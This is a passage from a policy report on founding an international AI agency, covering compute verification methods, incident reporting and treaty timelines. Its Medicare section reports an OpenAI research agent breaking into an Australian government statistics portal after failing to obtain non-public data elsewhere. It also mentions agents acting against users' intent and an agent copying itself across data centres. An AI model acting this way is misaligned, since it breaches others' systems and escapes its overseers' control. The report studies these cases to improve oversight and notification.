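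| Power meters | Sensors outside the chips show how hard they are working | Usable now for rough estimates, experimental for identifying training |
| Chip registry | An authority follows each numbered chip from the factory to the scrapyard | Possible soon |
| Location checks | A chip answers a coded signal, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Possible soon in software |
| Hardware reporting | A protected part of the chip counts its operations | Needs research |
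| Audits of training runs | Inspectors repeat parts of the training and compare the results | Needs research |
| Joint control | Chips start a large run only after several governments approve it | No prototype |

The methods that need no new technology mostly need access or cooperation. Inspectors can already visit a data centre if the government agrees. Whistleblowers can help without their government's consent, but Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small team inside an intelligence service could keep a secret much more easily than a large company, which would struggle to keep thousands of employees quiet.

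Audits would give stronger evidence about a declared training run. During training, a developer would regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and record the data used. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched the developer's saved copies. Ansari considers the existing procedures immature. Even mature procedures could only confirm what the developer declared, so somebody would still have to show that the developer was not training another model on other chips.

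Chips that report their own activity could help with this. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started in early 2027, inspectors could rely on the chips sometime between 2032 and 2035.

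Sensors outside the chip might be ready sooner, and two studies from the autumn of 2026 are encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded the current during permitted work. The system then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short recordings that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. But an operator could evade detection by secretly training a model while inspectors made the first recordings.

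*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked at a whole data centre. Training makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly, about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. In simulations, a meter at the site's power input detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide. Neither study tested a real data centre with thousands of chips, so the obvious next step would be a pilot project at a willing company.

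Researchers disagree about how much this would help to verify a treaty. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, given enough political will and some participation from the monitored countries. These views are largely compatible, because governments could use crude methods at once, such as stationing inspectors in data centres and switching off chips that nobody can check. Better technology would let them check chips without interrupting legitimate work or seeing company secrets, which would make an agreement much easier to accept.

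Chinese and Western researchers have shown some interest in AI verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with contributors from both groups, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss checks based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more testing with public authorities and industry.

### One training run in numbers

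A simple calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed:

- One chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
- It would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds for the whole job, or about 2.9 million days.
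- A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

Such a cluster draws about 100 MW, ten times the level at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre, so it would be difficult to hide.

A company needs fewer chips if it uses newer ones. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision. At that speed, the job takes 1.3 million chip-days, so about 44,000 chips can finish it in 29 days. Electricity use falls less steeply than the number of chips, because each B200 draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100.

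Better training methods have a larger effect. If developers became ten times more efficient, they could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a two-thirds yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take a little over two years.

| Case | Chip-days | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | Chance of finding a hidden site |
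|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, today's methods | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 100 MW | High |
| B200, today's methods | 1.3 million | 44,000 | 63 MW | High |
| H100, methods ten times better | 290,000 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Uncertain, at the limit for satellites |
| B200, methods ten times better | 130,000 | 4,400 | 6 MW | Low without a tip-off |

The last column assumes that the operator has not disguised the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might be able to hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger number would be hard. A longer training run is also easier to hide because it needs fewer chips. With B200s and the better methods, a company that stretched the run to four months would need only about 1,100 chips and 1.6 MW.

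The more efficient run would also fall below a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, as they would under the compute cap, and eventually inspectors would have to look for sites they can't find.

How much this matters depends on what governments fear. If they worry about a rival gaining a decisive lead, they need to watch the largest training runs, which will probably stay large because everyone benefits from better methods. If they worry about a fixed ability, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon, verification can only delay it, because the computing needed keeps falling. A delay of a few years might still be valuable if governments used it to prepare.

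### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was technically "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the ease with which AI spreads and becomes part of other systems. These are good reasons to doubt a treaty on how people use AI, but they are less convincing against a treaty on very large training runs, which few organisations can afford. His point about secrecy applies to both.

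The moving threshold is probably the biggest difference from the nuclear case. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends largely on physics, and the IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram threshold for decades. An AI limit could be out of date within a year or two. Ansari also lists several ways to get around a limit, such as improving an existing model with a small amount of further training, training a new model to imitate a stronger one, or giving a model more computing time when people use it.

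Recovering a stolen AI model, unlike recovering stolen plutonium, may not stop the thief from using it, because models are easy to copy. Inspectors therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it ends. Supporters of nuclear-style verification can reply that a model needs chips to run as well as to train. A country would find it hard to use a forbidden model on a large scale without computing power that inspectors could notice. But a thief who wanted the model for a single cyberattack would need much less computing power.

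Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. A treaty could stop their developers from training more powerful versions in member countries, because open models need training runs just as closed ones do. It could do nothing about models already released, and those will be more capable the later governments begin.

Private ownership looks like a smaller obstacle. Private companies run many nuclear power stations, and the IAEA set aside an evening of its 2026 safeguards symposium to show how it works with industry, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already monitor many private commercial facilities continuously. Data centres raise one unusual difficulty, though, since a single building may hold the confidential files of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI training.

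The best argument for the nuclear comparison is that very few companies can make frontier chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how narrow the supply chain is:

- ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the final step of packaging them with memory.
- Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory that AI chips need.

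An agency could place inspectors at the few factories that make AI chips and register each new chip before it ships. AI may be easier to control in this way than uranium, which companies mine in many countries. Registration would also make hidden data centres less of a problem over time, because old chips wear out and the owners would have no legal way to replace them.

The factories can't account for chips they have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million of these would remain untraced even after a serious effort to find them. Most of them probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But someone who collected a million chips as fast as an H100 in one place could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. The registry would also miss consumer graphics chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their study. Ansari reports that start-ups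 have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. These models are small by frontier standards, but the method could one day let a developer do without large data centres.

It is also unclear how long the supply chain will stay this narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little change in the coming years, while Ansari warns that the opportunity is already shrinking. Governments that want to keep the option of a treaty could start a chip registry now, before they agree on any limits. The registry would cost little compared with the chips, and the records would be very hard to reconstruct later.

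### Secrets and the time to respond

Better inspection can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could also be spies. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year allowed underground tests.

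Daley expects the same conflict over AI. Records that prove how a company used its chips may also reveal how it trains its models, and AI could help the other side learn more from those records than their owner meant to share. Showing inspectors less leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand stricter checks. Engineers may find ways to confirm a few facts without exposing anything else, but Baker and colleagues say that many of the necessary technologies still have to be built or thoroughly tested.

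Even perfect detection would leave little time to respond. The training run in the example takes 29 days, while Iran's case took more than four years to go from discovery to sanctions. If an AI agency waited for the Security Council to act, the company would finish the model first. To intervene in time, the agency would need to know about large runs before they began and have people or equipment in the data centre throughout. Koopmanschap and Barten note that someone could then cut the power to the whole site as a last resort.

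This would work against a company that defied its own government, but a government could lock the inspectors out and carry on. Other governments would at least know that something was wrong.

Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance and let a joint body check the declarations. Both could keep developing AI, and each would be less likely to be taken by surprise. Such an agreement makes sense only if both expect any lead in AI to be temporary. A country that believed it was about to gain a permanent advantage would have no reason to warn its rival, however good the inspection technology was.

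## How a cross-border AI incident would be handled now and under an agency

Receiving incident reports is much less intrusive than verification, because a government that hears early about an AI accident abroad can repair a server or warn its citizens without sending an inspector into a data centre. Incident reporting still works badly, though, as Australia found out in 2026.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

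Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was training a model that it used only internally, without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). An agent running on the model was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal.

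The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept its access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", because the data were aggregated statistics (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). The news travelled slowly, though:

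- **19 June** (Australian time): the agent breaches the portal.
- **12 August**: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September**: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September**: staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September**: the agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.
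- **19 September**: the news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September**: Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).
- **23 September**: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York, where he is attending the UN General Assembly.

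Australia received notice 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but did not notify Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to warn people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

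The Australian government added nine days to the delay. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described national rules that the government was proposing. The prime minister's office heard of such an incident the next day. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit this kind of incident.

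### Did anyone have to tell Australia?

Australian law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, and organisations that hold personal information must report serious leaks. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, which in this case did not know about it. A government taskforce examined whether the breach itself was illegal. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

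International law may require a government that knows of a danger on its territory to warn foreigners who are about to run into it. The basis for this duty is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. But governments disagree about how far the duty extends to computer networks, and it would have bound the United States only if American officials knew what OpenAI's agent had done.

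Reporting schemes for AI do exist outside the UN, but each has a limited territory or no legal force.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would it have alerted Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened | Usually 15 days, or two for the worst disruptions | No, the incident happened outside the EU |
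| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Developers to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay", or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under a voluntary code | Not directly, since the office has no duty to pass the report on |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Developers to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, it mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe |
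| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | None | Only if somebody volunteered |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies to the Australian government | "Rapidly" | Yes, but the bill is due only in 2027 |

The second EU scheme comes closest. OpenAI has signed the code, and a five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 17 August. But the AI Act covers models on the European market, so a company could argue that an experimental model used only internally falls outside it. Even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels, and the EU's confidentiality rules might have prevented officials there from sharing it.

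The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, is a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It lets governments compare incidents they would otherwise describe in different ways, but it does not alert them when an incident happens. Public databases have a similar use. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page now lists the Medicare case under 18 June, the American date, but its editors could add the case only after somebody made it public.

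### What the UN bodies could have done

The Scientific Panel could have studied the Medicare breach if it had known about it. OpenAI had known about that breach for more than a month when the Panel announced its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, but Albanese did not announce the Medicare breach until two days later. Resolution 79/325 does not require anyone to tell the Panel about an incident, and the Panel's 40 experts work part-time, so they could hardly run an emergency desk.

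The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, so it cannot receive urgent warnings. When it met in July, the Medicare breach was less than three weeks old and still undiscovered. Participants could discuss the case in New York in May 2027, almost eleven months after the breach, and governments could then agree on a common form for incident reports.

Guterres could have called OpenAI or offered to put the two sides in touch. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him alert the Security Council to threats to international peace, but unauthorised access to health statistics is clearly not such a threat. His digital office could pass on a message, but it has no mandate to run a reporting system.

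The ITU has helped many countries set up national teams to respond to computer security incidents, though Australia already had one. Without this help, a country that has no team might have nobody to read a warning. ITU members could also adopt a reporting form as a technical standard, but Resolution 214 gives the ITU no role in receiving incident reports.

The most useful UN tool is a directory outside the AI bodies, which the UN's disarmament office has managed since 2024. In it, more than 100 governments name technical and diplomatic contacts for serious computer security incidents. The United States could have used it to reach the right Australian officials within hours. But the directory connects governments, using it is voluntary, and nobody had required OpenAI to inform Washington.

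Australia was in a relatively good position because it is a close American ally with its own signals intelligence agency. A poor country with no incident response team could have left the same email unread.

### What Chernobyl changed

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had set off radiation alarms. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September that year. It entered into force a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. The United States, the Soviet Union and China joined within about two years.

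The duty to notify arises when an accident at a reactor or another listed facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must then act as follows:

1. It notifies the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and it notifies the IAEA as well.
2. It gives the time, the place and the nature of the accident.
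3. It follows up with what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and updates this as the situation develops.
4. It answers requests for more information from affected states.

Every party must name a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available around the clock. The state can mark information as confidential. A separate article makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

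Serious nuclear accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of how well states report them, and that evidence is mixed. Japanese authorities were reporting to the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In April, South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. Japan said it had no obligation to, because it did not expect the release to endanger other countries. The treaty leaves that judgment to the state where the accident happened, which is also the state an announcement would embarrass most.

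A worse failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels harmless there. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied responsibility and no other state reported an accident. Some state had evidently kept silent about the release, and the IAEA could not compel anyone to explain.

AI incidents are harder to detect than nuclear accidents. Other countries can measure fallout even if the responsible government admits nothing, but the victim of the Medicare breach did not detect it. An AI convention would therefore depend much more on developers being honest and monitoring their own systems carefully.

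### The minimum an AI convention would need

Notice should be required when an AI system, whether internal or released, gets past an access control in another country without permission, changes or damages a computer system there, or escapes its developer's control and could reach other countries. A developer can observe these events. Merely reading a public web page should not require notice. The rule should not copy the nuclear wording, because if notice were due only for incidents that could matter for another state's safety, the American government could reasonably have decided that aggregated statistics did not qualify.

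Developers could have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to suspect one, or 24 hours if the system is still active. They would be free to send an incomplete first notice and correct it later, which would address Kwon's explanation for the delay. Because treaties bind states, each member would have to write this duty into its own law and penalise companies that ignored it.

The notice would go to one national contact point in the affected country, staffed day and night, with copies to the developer's government and an international secretariat. The secretariat would warn other countries that use the same vulnerable software.

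Technical details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so the recipients of an incident report would keep them secret until the owner had fixed the flaw. Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them. The Australian review recommended exploring protection for disclosures by developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A sensible version would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the incident by other means, so that a company could not escape penalties just by reporting it.

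Under these rules, and assuming that OpenAI first suspected the breach on 12 August, the case would have gone like this:

| Stage | What happened | With the 72-hour duty | With monthly log reviews as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the breach | 12 August | 12 August | 19 July |
| Notice reaches Australia | 10 September | 15 August | 22 July |
| An official reads it | 11 September | 15 August | 22 July |
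| Days from breach to notice | 83 | 57 | 33 |

A deadline alone would have shortened the wait by 26 days, which is less than a third. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts when a company suspects an incident may even give it a reason not to look. The last column therefore adds a duty to keep records of agents' actions and review them within 30 days. This could be expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents. But checking records as they come in should be easier than reconstructing months of them.

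The convention would have gaps. Governments would almost certainly exempt military and intelligence systems, as they did for nuclear weapons. A developer in a country that had not joined would have no duty to report an incident, and a hacker who misused a downloaded model would not report doing so. The convention would work best for accidents at large, identifiable companies, such as the Medicare case.

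### A secretariat or an agency?

The Chernobyl convention gave an additional task to the IAEA, then 29 years old, rather than creating a new organisation. An AI version of the convention would need a secure way to send messages, an up-to-date list of contacts, and people who can recognise when two reports describe the same problem. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about six people, allowing for holidays and illness. With a second person on each shift and a few analysts and lawyers, 20 staff would probably be enough to start.

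The number of reports also looks manageable. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, which had done things their users did not intend. That was a backlog from one company. Such an office could handle a few hundred notices a year, or about one a day, from several developers, but a sudden wave of incidents might overwhelm it.

The secretariat could be attached to the OECD, the ITU or the UN's disarmament office. The OECD already has a reporting form, but China is not a member. The ITU has technical staff and nearly universal membership, but any new AI task would reopen the argument over its mandate. The disarmament office looks like the best choice, since its directory already reaches the relevant officials in most countries and both leading AI powers take part in the UN's work on computer security. It would need dedicated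 money, given the UN's cash crisis, and a mandate that covers accidents by companies as well as hostile acts by states. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help develop practical ways of disclosing such incidents, so a trial could begin before any treaty.

An agency would add the power to check whether a report was true and complete. Under the certification design, it could check whether the United States had a working reporting law and threaten to withdraw the country's certificate if it did not. An agency with inspectors could demand OpenAI's records. But most proposed inspections concentrate on chips and large training runs, and counting chips would not have revealed a few unauthorised requests to a server in Australia.

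Countries investigate aviation accidents without a global inspectorate. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. The inquiry is meant to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. An AI convention could likewise let the affected country lead an investigation and oblige the developer's government to obtain the relevant records. Under such a convention, Australia would have had a right to evidence that it could otherwise get only if OpenAI cooperated.

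This would be enough for an incident like the Medicare breach, where the company came forward and the agent had stopped. A secretariat could do much less if a developer denied an incident, as Russia did over the ruthenium, or if an agent were still copying itself between data centres in several countries. The secretariat could alert every government on its list within minutes, but each would decide for itself whether to shut down the machines on its territory.

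## How an agency could be founded, and how long it would take

An existing UN office could open a desk for incident reports. Certifying countries, inspecting developers or capping training compute would need a stronger legal basis, and governments have five ways to create one. These range from a vote in the General Assembly, which is easy to win but gives an agency little power, to a treaty between the leading AI states.

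### A resolution, or more work for the ITU

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the UN Charter by a simple majority, although decisions on the budget need two-thirds of the members voting. Countries don't have to ratify the decision and can't veto it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), governments promised the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 22 September 2024 and created them on 26 August 2025, so this route took eleven months.

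A subsidiary body could hire staff, test models at a developer's invitation and keep a register of large training runs. In 1991 the General Assembly set up a similar register for weapons, in which governments report the tanks and missiles they import and export. Reporting is voluntary, and many governments don't do it. An AI register would have the same weakness, because the Assembly cannot order a state to report or to admit an inspector.

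Governments could also widen the mandate of the ITU. Its members can reinterpret their own resolutions at any Plenipotentiary Conference, but a lasting change would mean amending the ITU Constitution. Article 55 sets out the steps:

1. A member state submits the amendment at least eight months before the conference.
2. Two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a vote approve it. If all 179 members that came to Doha had a vote, that would be 120.
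3. The conference fixes a date, and the amendment takes effect among the states that have ratified it by then.

The ITU's next regular conference is due in 2030. Amendments signed in Antalya on 24 November 2006 took effect on 1 January 2008, according to a UK government treaty paper (2016). At that pace, an AI amendment signed in 2030 would take effect around the start of 2032. Two-thirds of all members could call an extraordinary conference sooner, but members have shown little interest in rewriting the treaty. The ITU says they set up a working group on a "stable" constitution in 2010.

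An amendment to the ITU's Constitution could authorise it to set standards for frontier models, and perhaps to make binding AI regulations like its radio rules. The amendment could not bind members that declined to ratify it. The United States, for example, could decline and remain under the old text while keeping its membership and vote.

### Three kinds of treaty

A framework convention sets general aims and regular meetings, and leaves specific obligations to protocols that states join separately. This worked well for the ozone layer. Governments adopted a convention in March 1985 that required no specific cuts in pollution. Two months later British scientists published evidence of a hole over Antarctica, and by September 1987 governments had agreed on a protocol limiting the chemicals responsible. The approach has worked less well for climate change. Governments adopted a convention in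 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never joined it.

A framework convention on AI could provide a secretariat, reporting duties and a place to negotiate quickly after a serious accident. It would have no inspectors until enough states accepted a protocol that created them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a framework convention on AI in 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, but lets parties choose how to apply it to the private sector. If an agency's founding treaty had a similar clause, each government might decide for itself how far the rules applied to its own AI companies.

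A free-standing treaty creates an organisation and its powers in a single text. The parties can give the organisation any powers they are willing to accept, including inspectors with a right of entry and the right to report directly to the Security Council. States that do not join have no obligations under the treaty.

A government can found an organisation this way quickly if it asks little of the members, as China has just shown. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai less than a year later, on 16 July 2026 (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). Yicai reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. The organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing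 countries, and a treaty that let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would surely have taken longer.

The most ambitious route is a treaty among a few leading states that others may join later. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP began. Two governments can negotiate faster than 193, and these two could give the agency real power over most frontier development. They could not oblige France or India to accept the agency, though they might offer them access to chips or threaten them with sanctions. The agency would still start without the broad consent that a UN process provides.

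The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. In September, Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that they had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

### What four ratification clauses did

Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to consider joining. The treaty takes effect when enough states have ratified it. The drafters decide what counts as enough, and their choice has made a difference of decades in how long treaties take to come into effect.

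| Organisation or treaty | Work began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 1 November 1944 | 7 December 1944 | 4 April 1947 | Any 26 states |
| IAEA | 8 December 1953 | 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 18 states, including three of five named powers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention and its organisation, the OPCW | About 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Any 65 states, then a wait of 180 days |
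| Nuclear test ban treaty | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | All 44 named states |

The aviation treaty needed ratification by any 26 states, half the number that signed it in Chicago. This still took more than two years. The delay did little harm, because a second agreement signed there created a provisional organisation, which was at work by the summer of 1945.

The IAEA's clause required at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to ratify. According to the list of ratifications printed with the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), twenty states had ratified by 19 July 1957, two more than necessary, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them. The other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, and the agency came into being that day. The clause delayed the agency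 by less than two weeks and kept it from starting without the countries whose technology it was supposed to share. Because the clause required only three of the five, no single power could block the agency.

The chemical weapons treaty did not require ratification by any particular country. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary supplied that ratification in late 1996, and 22 more states joined during the 180 days, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy. The United States was one of them, joining four days before the treaty took effect. A country that stayed out would have had no seat on the first executive council and faced restrictions on its trade in certain chemicals, so the approaching date put pressure on the US Senate. Russia ratified later in 1997.

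The test ban treaty lists the 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Nine ratifications are still missing. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* names China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. The number rose from eight when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still appealing to these countries to ratify, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

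### The Baruch Plan and the weaker agency that followed

The IAEA was the second American attempt at an atomic agency. The first came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

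The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the United States destroying its bombs before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto. The Soviet government had good reasons to be suspicious. Inspectors would have travelled around the country while its scientists were secretly building a bomb, most members of the new authority would probably have been friendly to Washington, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge even if they destroyed their weapons. The commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

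President Eisenhower asked for much less when he proposed the IAEA in December 1953. Both superpowers had the bomb by then, so the agency did not threaten to keep one of them permanently behind the other. In May 1954 the US government assured Moscow that the proposal was not meant to control atomic weapons. The Statute let the agency apply safeguards only to its own projects or where states asked for them. The agency would inspect countries that received nuclear help, but mostly not those that supplied it. Seventy states signed the Statute on the first day, according to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament.

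The IAEA grew slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Comprehensive safeguards came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's Board approved the model agreement for them in 1971, more than 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

The IAEA gained its stronger powers after it was founded, which gives some support to the idea of starting with a modest AI agency. But those powers were over countries without nuclear weapons, and both superpowers at the time wanted to stop those countries from getting them. An AI agency would need such powers over the superpowers themselves.

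A plan to cap training compute would run into some of the difficulties the Baruch Plan did, because the country in second place would have to stop while behind. But the gap is much smaller this time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China would give up less by stopping than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, and the United States has no monopoly to protect.

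### The dates for AI

Suppose governments open talks on an agency on 1 October 2027, just after the review of the Global Digital Compact is due to begin. This is optimistic, since the Compact does not even mention an agency, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes. Applying the earlier timetables to that date gives the following results:

| Precedent | Time from first step to entry into force | Equivalent date for AI |
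|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 2 years and 5 months | March 2030 |
| IAEA | Almost 3 years and 8 months | May 2031 |
| Median of the four treaties | About 10 years | Late 2037 |
| Chemical weapons | Between 16 and 17 years | About 2044 |
| IAEA, up to comprehensive safeguards | More than 17 years | About 2045 |
| Nuclear test ban | Still waiting after more than 30 years | None |

The median is a very rough guide because it falls halfway between the IAEA and the chemical weapons treaty, whose timelines differ by 13 years. It may also be too optimistic, since these treaties are famous partly because governments finished writing them, and many other proposals never got that far.

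Forecast timelines for AI progress are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the first of these systems will arrive more than two years before an agency founded as quickly as the one for civil aviation, and perhaps before the talks to found it begin.

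This forecast could easily change again. It rests mainly on an estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models and made the estimate, would not be surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. One of the simpler methods in the update, based on self-reported gains in productivity, gives a date of mid-2028. Even so, the forecast would have to be several years too early for an agency on the IAEA's timetable to arrive in time, and about a decade too early for one on the median timetable.

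Governments could finish sooner, in August 2028, if they drafted the treaty as quickly as the delegates in Chicago did and ratified it as quickly as the IAEA Statute was ratified. That would take about ten months. The Chicago delegates were wartime allies with a common interest in air travel, so negotiators on AI would probably need longer.

A few treaties have taken effect faster. The UN Charter took effect six months after the San Francisco conference opened, and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents six months after the Chernobyl accident. But the great powers had prepared a draft of the Charter before the conference, and the notification convention gave a limited task to an existing agency.

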